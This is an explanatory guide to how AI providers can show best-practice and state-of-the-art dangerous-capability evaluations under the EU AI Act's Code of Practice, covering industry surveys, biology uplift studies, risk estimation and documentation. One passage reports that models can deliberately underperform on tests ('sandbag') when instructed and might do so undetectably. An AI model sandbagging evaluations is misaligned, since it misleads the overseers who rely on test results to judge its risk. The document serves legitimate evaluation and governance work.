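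An outside evaluator's involvement does not always confirm a company's claims. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. METR had not seen those results, so it had only OpenAI's word. Payment can also reduce an evaluator's independence, a concern the Future of Life Institute raised about external tests for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

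The grades measure how certain it is that a company follows a practice, not whether the company follows it well or considers it the best method. For example, an evaluator could confirm beyond doubt that a company runs an outdated test.

### Why silence does not prove absence

The most complete evidence about signatories is confidential. They send their Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. CSET points out that they have to publish summaries only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A provider could therefore run a demanding uplift study, describe it fully to the AI Office and never mention it in public.

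Companies also have legitimate reasons to leave things out. A detailed account of a biological test could help an attacker, and publishing the test questions could put them in training data. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. To fill some of the gaps, it sent a 35-question survey to nine companies, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

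For this reason, "unknown" needs its own category. Suppose a group has *N* providers, *y* of them demonstrably follow a practice, and the evidence on *u* of them is missing. The true share then lies between

*y* / *N* and (*y* + *u*) / *N*.

If five of ten providers demonstrably follow a practice, two say they don't and three are silent, the share that follows it is between 50% and 80%. The public evidence is then insufficient to determine whether the practice meets a threshold of three quarters. If four had said they don't follow it and only one had been silent, the share could be at most 60%, and the practice would fall below the threshold.

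An analyst needs positive evidence to classify a company as not following a practice, and some companies provide it themselves. Cohere's framework explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and autonomous replication, saying that research on them is immature. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only after its staff had already used the model broadly for a period.

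The AI Office can measure how widely a practice is accepted much better than outsiders can, because it can compare all the signatories' Model Reports. It could publish totals, such as how many providers ran an uplift study before their last major release, without naming the companies or describing the tests. Until it does, providers have to defend claims about best practice with public evidence, while the officials reviewing those claims may already know they are wrong.

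### What the main surveys measured

SaferAI's study is the most detailed. Its researchers scored the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI on 65 criteria, each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion would have scored 54%.

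These percentages do not measure compliance with the Code, because the criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some are stricter than the Code. For example, SaferAI expects a company to state its maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, whereas under the Code a signatory may express its risk estimates in words. The researchers suggested that future work could map their criteria to the Code. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

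METR checked only whether each of the same twelve companies' policies contained a given element. This produces clearer counts but hides differences in strength. METR found that nine policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations, but SaferAI scored seven of the twelve companies at 10% or less on evaluation frequency because they did not commit to regular testing. Only Anthropic and Naver scored 90% or more. The two surveys agree more closely on elicitation. METR found it in seven policies, and SaferAI gave five companies zero on whether they explained how their elicitation methods match what attackers could do.

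Both surveys looked only at companies that had published a framework, which makes practices seem more widespread than they are. Twenty companies eventually made the Seoul commitments, but eight of them had not published a framework for severe risks by late 2025. The eight included Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eleven of the twelve published policies (92%) mention biological or chemical weapons, but those eleven come from only 55% of the companies that had promised a policy.

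The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. No company scored above a C+ overall. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F.

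A grade is a poor measure of acceptance because it combines many practices and depends on the graders' views about what matters. SaferAI placed Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI attributes such differences to its narrower focus, saying that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while broader ratings also count published research and safety reports. Findings on individual practices are much more useful than rankings for supporting a claim about best practice.

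### Which practices are common and which are rare

The table combines findings from these surveys. The counts for particular risks come from METR's list of what each policy covers.

| Practice | Companies | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Framework covers biological or chemical weapons | 11 of 12 | METR, December 2025 |
| Framework covers cyberattacks | 10 of 12, or 11 if Cohere's "malware" category counts | METR, December 2025 |
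| Framework sets capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | METR, December 2025 |
| Framework has conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | METR, December 2025 |
| Framework covers manipulation | 2 of 12 | METR, December 2025 |
| Framework states accepted risk as probability and severity | 0 of 12 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
| Company ran an uplift study on its flagship model | 0 of 9 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |

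Attention to biological and cyber risks is the clearest common practice, although a developer that includes a risk in its framework has only committed to test for it. The Future of Life Institute found documented testing processes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, weaker testing at Meta and xAI, and little or nothing at the other four developers. This is enough to conclude that leading American developers accept the need to test for these risks, but the evidence for the whole industry is weaker. The agreement also does not extend to any particular test.

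Quantified estimates of risk are rare. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not specify what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI sets a threshold for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no equivalent for loss of control. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but SaferAI could not see a link between the formula and specific risk scenarios. None of the twelve companies published probability and severity scores for its risk models.

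Justified safety margins are also rare. SaferAI checked whether companies explained why their safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the level they accept, which is close to what a justified margin requires. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for linking its security levels to specific threats. Six companies scored 10% or less. No company set a substantial numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

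External testing is fairly common at the largest developers, but deep access is not. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most outside evaluators get "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal data or the ability to fine-tune it, and "white-box" access gives full access to its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues found a few past examples of grey-box access but no case of external evaluators trying white-box access on a closed commercial model.

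In the Code's terms, Charnock and colleagues classed black-box access as best practice, grey-box access as the state of the art, and white-box access as "more innovative". This is plausible, but they based the best-practice level partly on the Code's own requirements. That level includes at least 20 business days of testing. The Code gives 20 days as an example of an appropriate period, but this does not show that providers accept 20 days as best, and evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues also caution that they used only public information and that the levels will need updating.

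The number of companies that have run uplift studies depends on whether the count covers only current flagship models or also includes earlier ones. In the 2026 index, no company had run an uplift study on its flagship model, but METR notes that Anthropic had used uplift trials to evaluate the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For a provider preparing a new release, the flagship count is more relevant to what its competitors do now, while the broader count helps to show that such studies are feasible.

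### How far the Code goes beyond industry practice

In July 2025, CSET concluded that the Safety and Security chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". CSET pointed to assessments in which companies had hardly defined acceptable risk, and to a finding that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

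The later surveys support this conclusion for some requirements more than others. The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, but only two of the twelve frameworks, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, covered it. The Code also generally requires independent external evaluators, and the Future of Life Institute found almost no genuinely independent review. However, most of the published frameworks already contained capability thresholds, so the Code's requirement for risk tiers mainly added conditions to an existing practice.

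CSET was also writing before the duties applied. The Future of Life Institute's index found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The gap between the Code and industry practice has therefore narrowed in some places and probably widened in others.

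The Code asks for more than companies were doing, so its text cannot be used as a record of best practice. A signatory must meet the Code's express requirements, such as assessing manipulation, even if no company has ever done so. Counting how many providers follow a practice helps mainly where the Code leaves the method open, for example on how many manipulation scenarios are appropriate.

### How the choice of group changes the result

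The following illustrative count uses two practices for public frameworks from METR's December 2025 survey: setting capability thresholds and covering manipulation. It takes the signatories from the European Commission's list, which contains 21 companies plus xAI for the safety chapter. The count assumes that seven of them have a model with systemic risk: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. This assumption is not a finding about which companies the law covers.

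| Group | Size | Public capability thresholds | Manipulation in a public framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories of the safety chapter | 22 | 6 (27%) | 1 (5%) |
| Signatories assumed to have a covered model | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 (14%) |
| The same seven and Meta | 8 | 7 (88%) | 1 (13%) |
| The same eight and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 11 | 7 (64%) | 1 (9%) |

With a cutoff of two thirds or three quarters, public capability thresholds fail among all signatories, pass among those with covered models, pass more clearly when Meta is added, and fail again once the three Chinese developers are added. The result for manipulation is the same for every group. A provider can be much more confident in a result that stays the same under reasonable changes to the group.

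The first row uses the wrong group, because many signatories offer only smaller models. The second leaves out companies that refused to sign, although the Code's definition includes them if they have a covered model on the EU market. The choice between the last two rows depends on whether the Chinese developers have covered models on that market. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would help to settle that question, but according to an undated article by the law firm Metaverse Law, the list had not yet appeared.

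The shares also depend on which companies are counted. If Cohere also had a covered model, the share in the second row would fall from six of seven to six of eight, or 75%, because METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework. Another company without capability thresholds would lower it to six of nine, or 67%, which would meet a two-thirds requirement but not a three-quarters one.

The table also counts only what companies have published. Mistral had no public framework, but as a signatory it may have sent one with thresholds to the AI Office. If the practice is having thresholds, whether or not they are published, it is unknown whether Mistral and the three Chinese developers follow it. The share in the last row then lies between 64% and 100%, so the table neither establishes nor rules out that the practice is widely accepted.

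### Why a common practice may not be the best one

One objection to measuring acceptance is that a widely used method is not necessarily a good one. Developers may share a method because it is cheap, because a supplier offers it or because nobody has questioned it. Companies used the easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test for two of the three models that Reed and colleagues examined, yet it failed to show that o3 was better than o1. In fairness to OpenAI, the test's designers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

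The Code's requirement that providers accept a method as the best one partly answers the objection. An analyst therefore needs to count a method's users and find evidence of what they think of it. Useful evidence includes a company's explanation of why it chose a test over others, whether it relies on the test for its most serious decisions, and whether it is willing to keep paying for the test when a cheaper one is available.

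A company's behaviour does not always show what it accepts as best practice. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause, and that some had cited competitors' behaviour. A company that relaxes a promise because its rivals might not keep theirs is giving a commercial or strategic reason. It has not argued that a conditional promise reduces the risk more effectively than a firm one, so its behaviour is not evidence that it accepts the weaker promise as best. An analyst who counted only behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that conditional promises were becoming best practice.

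Distinguishing endorsement from use can also help the case for a rare practice, such as long uplift studies, that providers praise in their publications but seldom use. Such praise would deserve some scepticism, because providers can recommend an expensive method without paying to use it. It would carry more weight if the companies had run such studies before or had explained which decisions a cheaper test could not support.

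It makes sense for a provider to record whether each company follows the practice and whether that company has given reasons for considering it the best available. If most companies have done both, the case for best practice is strong. If the practice is common but no company has defended it on its merits, the provider still needs evidence that other providers accept it as best.

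## Finding the state of the art for a method

A provider can establish best practice by counting how many companies follow a practice, but where the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods, the provider has to search the research literature. It also has to judge whether the best method it finds is good enough for the decision, which is often harder.

### A search procedure

The Code does not prescribe how to search. These steps produce a result that someone else can check:

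1. Write down the question and the date. "Biological risk" is too broad to search for, while "does this model help novices with dangerous laboratory work?" is narrow enough.
2. Start from a recent review, then follow its references back and look for later work that cites them.
3. Search preprint servers, developers' safety reports, government institutes and the websites of independent evaluators separately, because none of them is complete.
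4. Separate methods that someone has demonstrated from methods that someone has only proposed.
5. Compare the demonstrated methods on validity and reproducibility, the Code's quality tests.
6. Keep a dated record of the search, including the methods rejected and the reasons.

For the biology question, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) is a good starting point and leads quickly to two large studies of novices from February 2026. A search that stopped there would miss a reanalysis that changes how one of them should be interpreted. The reanalysis appeared in November 2026 in the newsletter of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, rather than in a journal or on a preprint server.

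A method is demonstrated when someone has applied it to a capable model and published enough of the design and results for others to judge it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier frameworks for measuring how much models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nobody had tested those frameworks on people at scale, so they are proposals. The framework in the paper is demonstrated, because the researchers ran it with 527 participants.

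For some methods, a provider can find a study's headline result but not its design. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. A provider cannot copy or assess a study from its headline result, but it has good reason to ask AISI for the design.

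The Code's definition of the state of the art does not require the provider to be able to use the method. A provider without a laboratory can pay for a trial elsewhere, and the Frontier Model Forum has helped to fund one. If an evaluator refuses to share its private test questions, the provider can hire that evaluator or write comparable questions. Nobody may run some tests, such as carrying out a real attack to see whether the plan works. In those cases the state of the art is the best substitute, and the Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples.

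### Tests of the model alone

Researchers use four main kinds of test to find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology: question sets, expert red-teaming, graded planning tasks and uplift studies. Only uplift studies and some red-team exercises compare people who have the model with people who don't.

**Question sets** are the cheapest tests to run. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set. Models first beat that score in early 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. Such sets measure what a model knows, but not whether a novice would ask it the right questions or notice a wrong answer.

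Newer task sets are harder. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%), so the test can still measure progress. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had knowledge they failed to apply, so poor elicitation could understate what they can do. Each agent tried each task only once. Success in drug discovery is also only indirect evidence about misuse, as is success on the 100 routine tasks in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which test whether agents can interpret raw experimental data.

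**Expert red-teaming** can reveal dangers that a fixed set of questions misses. An expert who obtains a dangerous answer shows that the model can produce it, but not how much it adds to an internet search. A RAND study tested this by randomly giving some of its 15 red teams a model as well as internet access. Gupta and colleagues report that it found no significant difference in the viability of the teams' attack plans (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it used models from summer 2023.

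**Graded planning tasks** come closer to what an attacker would need. UK AISI asks models to write laboratory protocols, which other language models score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. The institute also checked selected protocols in a laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, but a person can still fail to carry out a good protocol.

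### Uplift studies with novices

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Two took place in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory work tried a basic genetic engineering task with bacteria.

The other laboratory study was much larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial conducted for the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus.

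The remaining three studies took place on computers or on paper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. UK AISI had non-experts write protocols. Gupta and colleagues had people with a little relevant education write attack plans, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

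| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result, with confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 staff with no laboratory experience | Model or internet only | Success at a basic laboratory task | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 77 with models and internet, 76 with internet only | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
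| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Models or internet only | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models (2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AISI | Non-experts | Models or internet only | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds 4.7 times as high with models (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 people with some biology education | Model or search engine | Expert ratings of written plans | No material uplift at the 5% significance level |

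UK AISI's figure of 4.7 compares odds, not probabilities, but Transformer reported it as models making success "almost five times more likely". If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the contrast between Zhang's study and Hong's that models may help much more with digital than physical work. This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues used question sets on which models already did well. Models alone often outscored the novices using them. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of four sets, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

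The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On other measures, participants with models did better. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

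*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, later reanalysed the results of a task that began with a decision participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right materials. The reanalysis found from their notebooks that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but acknowledge that the people who received bad advice might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

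Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a provider should not rely on an attacker's inexperience to prevent misuse, even where a trial finds little uplift.

Gupta and colleagues' negative result for biology is more informative because the same method found material uplift for radiological weapons. But they counted uplift as material only if the difference was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they improved an existing plan. Such a strict rule produces few false alarms but misses some real effects, which is usually the worse error in a safety decision.

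In early December 2026, the state of the art for this question combines two methods. The Active Site design, which measures progress step by step, is the strongest published test of hands-on help, and blind grading against preset thresholds is the strongest for planning. The Active Site design remains state of the art, but its results are out of date, so a provider releasing a model now cannot rely on a null result for models from mid-2025.

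### Cost, delay and when a cheaper test is enough

An agent can finish a question set in hours. GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per task on LabBench. Studies with people are far slower. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. The biology part alone produced 184 plans, each with four to six expert assessments, for a total of 736 to 1,104. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do a first round of grading if someone carefully checks their grades against those of human experts.

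A laboratory trial takes the most time. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended. Few providers could run such a trial before every release.

They don't always need to, because a cheaper test can sometimes rule the risk out:

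- **Question set:** The model clearly fails basic questions despite serious elicitation. Current frontier models are well past this point, so the result mostly helps providers of weaker or specialised models.
- **Graded planning task:** The model never produces a feasible plan. If it fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 60 failures put it below 5%. Repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent, so a provider needs a variety of tasks.
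- **Uplift study:** The whole confidence interval lies below the level of uplift that the provider considers dangerous.

The last condition is stricter than finding "no significant difference". Suppose a provider's risk tier begins where a model doubles a novice's chance of success. The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial has an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling. It would rule out a tripling, but only for the models, tasks and participants in the trial.

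A high score on a test that takes few resources does not prove that a model is dangerous. The provider can then run a more resource-intensive test, or assume that the model has reached the tier and focus on proving that its safeguards work.

### Risk modelling and estimation

Even a perfect uplift study would not measure risk, because risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm and how much damage they do.

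A qualitative matrix is the simplest format for an estimate. The provider might rate an attack "unlikely" with "high" impact, which is one of the Code's examples. A matrix is quick and doesn't imply more precision than the evidence supports. But "unlikely" could mean one in ten to one reader and one in a thousand to another, and the provider can't add up several such ratings to find the overall risk.

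Quantitative models break the estimate into parts. SaferAI, for instance, has published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × harm per success.

The inputs below are invented for illustration:

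| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 |
| Success rate | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per successful attack | €1 million | €1 million |
| **Harm per year** | **€10 million** | **€36 million** |

In this example, the model adds €26 million of harm a year. Each factor less than doubles, but together they multiply the harm by 3.6. An uplift study mainly helps estimate the success rate, so the other factors need other evidence, such as crime statistics, past incidents and expert judgement. Gupta and colleagues, for example, compared experts' estimates of success with how often known historical attempts had led to an attack.

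Uncertainty multiplies too. Suppose each figure in the right-hand column is a middle estimate that could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, and the harm could be anywhere from €0.4 million to €2.9 billion. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. If each factor is also log-normal (symmetrical on a scale of multiples) with a 90% range of three times either way, the combined 90% range is a factor of 3 to the power of √4, or 9, either way, which gives €4 million to €324 million.

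Under the same assumptions, the average harm is about €88 million, more than twice the middle estimate of €36 million in the table, because the rare bad outcomes are so large. A provider that multiplies its best guesses and reports the product would therefore understate the expected harm. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a more capable model may both attract more attackers and help them succeed.

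A risk estimate needs state-of-the-art methods behind it, whether it is given in words or numbers. A word such as "moderate" can summarise a careful model, as long as the AI Office can see the pathway, the inputs and the range. The word alone would not show that the provider had used any method. A precise figure based on guesses can look better founded than it is.

### Judging the quality of a test

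The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues explain each property and suggest ways to show that an evaluation has it.

**Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test itself. Hong and colleagues did well on most counts. They randomised participants, registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a model. But their study was weak in statistical power, which the glossary also lists under internal validity. The problem in Zhang and colleagues' study was that a few participants found questions from two of the sets online.

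**External validity** means that the results are a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. The glossary suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's. They also had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for advice, so a more skilled user might have gained more. These differences could bias the results in opposite directions, and further tests would be needed to show which matters more.

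**Reproducibility** means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This conflicts with the need to keep biology tests secret, but under the Code a provider can securely give the AI Office the data, code and methods that it keeps from the public.

Reporting standards such as STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, help readers apply these tests. Medicine has a much older equivalent for randomised trials, CONSORT, and Hong and colleagues followed its 2025 version. Gupta and colleagues' own framework adds a decision rule fixed before anyone sees the data, which a reporting checklist cannot provide.

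These standards overlap with the Model Report, in which a signatory must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines. Using STREAM would help a provider avoid omissions, but it would not improve a weak test, since a provider can describe an outdated question set completely and honestly.

### Gaps in safety benchmarks

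The state of the art is much better for some risks than for others. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is a review of the available tests, prepared for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It gives an outside expert's view, not the Commission's position. It used the Code's third draft and was written mainly to help decide which models count as having systemic risk.

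Vanschoren found that benchmarks of general capability are relatively mature, while safety benchmarks are still under development. One survey collected 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Evaluation of cybersecurity risks is "quite mature", several groups are working on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and evaluation of harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

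A search for the state of the art in testing for manipulation may therefore find only immature methods. The provider still has to use the best of them, but should treat the result as less reliable than one from an established cyber test. Vanschoren also warns that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries can get around them. He recommends adding red-teaming and monitoring after release. To limit costs, the study proposes reserving the most demanding tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk uses.

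### When the best available method is inadequate

Even the best method available can fail to give assessors the answer they need. One cause is saturation, where models already answer almost every test question correctly. Harder questions help for a while, but Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts are losing the ability to judge models' answers reliably.

Another cause is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately, or "sandbag", when instructed to. As of December 2025, it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. The Code requires elicitation techniques that minimise this kind of deception and lists a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk. But finding no sandbagging doesn't rule it out, because a model may sandbag too well for the provider to detect.

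A provider that uses a state-of-the-art method in such cases must still set a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". In the Active Site trial, for example, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. A provider that relies on similar forecasts should leave room for errors of that size, in either direction.

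Under recital (g), providers should also take current trends into account when they identify risks, as part of the precautionary principle. For biology, this means considering that newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025, even though nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with these models.

If the provider cannot show that the risk is acceptable with an appropriate margin, or can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. When it proceeds, its Model Report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, such as a new study that finds much greater uplift.

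The Code does not specify how large the safety margin should be or when evidence is too weak to support a release. Two providers with the same inconclusive trial result could choose different margins and reach opposite decisions, and each could defend its choice as appropriate. Researchers have proposed remedies for parts of this problem. Gupta and colleagues want evaluators to fix their thresholds before they collect data, Vanschoren wants more standardised and rigorous benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues want repeated tests in real laboratories as models improve.

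## Choosing a method and justifying it to the AI Office

Because the Code leaves so much to judgement, a provider's written reasons matter almost as much as its test results. The provider has to prove different things in those reasons depending on how it chooses to show compliance with Article 55.

### The routes to compliance

Articles 55(2) and 56 of the AI Act allow three routes:

| Route | What the provider must show | What it gains | Status in December 2026 |
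|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | That it keeps to the Code's commitments | Enforcement that concentrates on the Code, but no presumption of conformity | In use |
| Harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | A presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers | No standard for these models yet |
| Other adequate means | That its own measures satisfy Article 55 | Freedom to design its own assessment, but no presumption | In use by non-signatories |

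A harmonised standard would help a provider most, but none appears to exist for models with systemic risk. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for the AI Act since 2023, but the Commission's request to them concerned high-risk AI systems, so a provider cannot use those standards to claim a presumption of conformity under Article 55. International standards do not create that presumption either, although the Code states in recital (d) that signatories may be able to rely on them where they cover the same ground.

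The Code could lose its role once a harmonised standard is published. The Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". But a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers. If the first standard dealt with model evaluation and left out cybersecurity, a literal reading would leave providers with neither a code nor a standard to rely on for cybersecurity. Letting the Code continue to apply to whatever the standard omits would make more sense, but the Act does not settle the point.

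The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have by showing compliance in other ways. A signatory can take the Code's sequence of steps as given and concentrate on defending its methods at each step. A non-signatory such as Meta, if it has a covered model on the EU market, also has to defend its sequence of steps.

### What a signatory has to write down

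A signatory gives its reasons in three sets of documents. The first, the Framework, covers all the company's models. Samwald and colleagues require the company to justify in the Framework its criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk tiers, and when it runs lighter tests during development. The company must also forecast when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far and state its assumptions. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

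The Model Report covers a single model. Its main contents are:

- a description of the model, its versions, how the provider developed it and how it expects people to use it;
- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail;
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether anyone outside it had a say;
- the risk estimates, both with the safeguards in place and for the model with its full capabilities brought out;
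- the results of each relevant evaluation, with the method, the scoring and the random samples;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- reports from external evaluators, or the reasons for having none.

The third set stays with the company unless the AI Office asks for it. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment. It must also keep its justification for choosing any best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method that it relies on to comply with the Code.

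Measure 10.1 requires reasons even for a method that everyone uses. The Code does not prescribe a format, so an email thread could in principle contain an adequate justification. A record written before the test is much more convincing than one written after the AI Office asks for it, because by then the company knows the result and may have forgotten which alternatives it considered.

### A worked file

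The company Aldermoor and all the numbers in this example are invented. Aldermoor is about to release a model in the EU and needs to know whether it helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. Its staff propose two tests. A set of 300 private questions would cost €20,000 and take two days. An uplift study, in which 600 novices try harmless stand-in tasks, would cost €3 million and take four months.

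Aldermoor starts with the questions. The model gets 71% right, while human experts get 40%. That is far too high to rule the risk out, so Aldermoor has a good reason to pay for the study. It divides the participants at random into three equal groups, all with internet access:

| Group | Succeeded | Success rate | Ratio to internet only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 40 of 200 | 20% | |
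| Model without safeguards | 54 of 200 | 27% | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) |
| Model with safeguards | 44 of 200 | 22% | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.61) |

To calculate the intervals, let *a* be the number of successes with the model, *c* the number without it and *n* the size of each group. The limits are the ratio multiplied and divided by *e* to the power 1.96*s*, where

*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*n*).

For the model without safeguards, *s* is about 0.18, so the limits are 1.35 ÷ 1.43 and 1.35 × 1.43.

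Aldermoor's Framework has a risk tier that begins where a model doubles a novice's chance of success, which is a ratio of 2. Both intervals end below 2, so without a safety margin Aldermoor could release the model even with no safeguards. The Code requires a margin, and Aldermoor builds one from three allowances:

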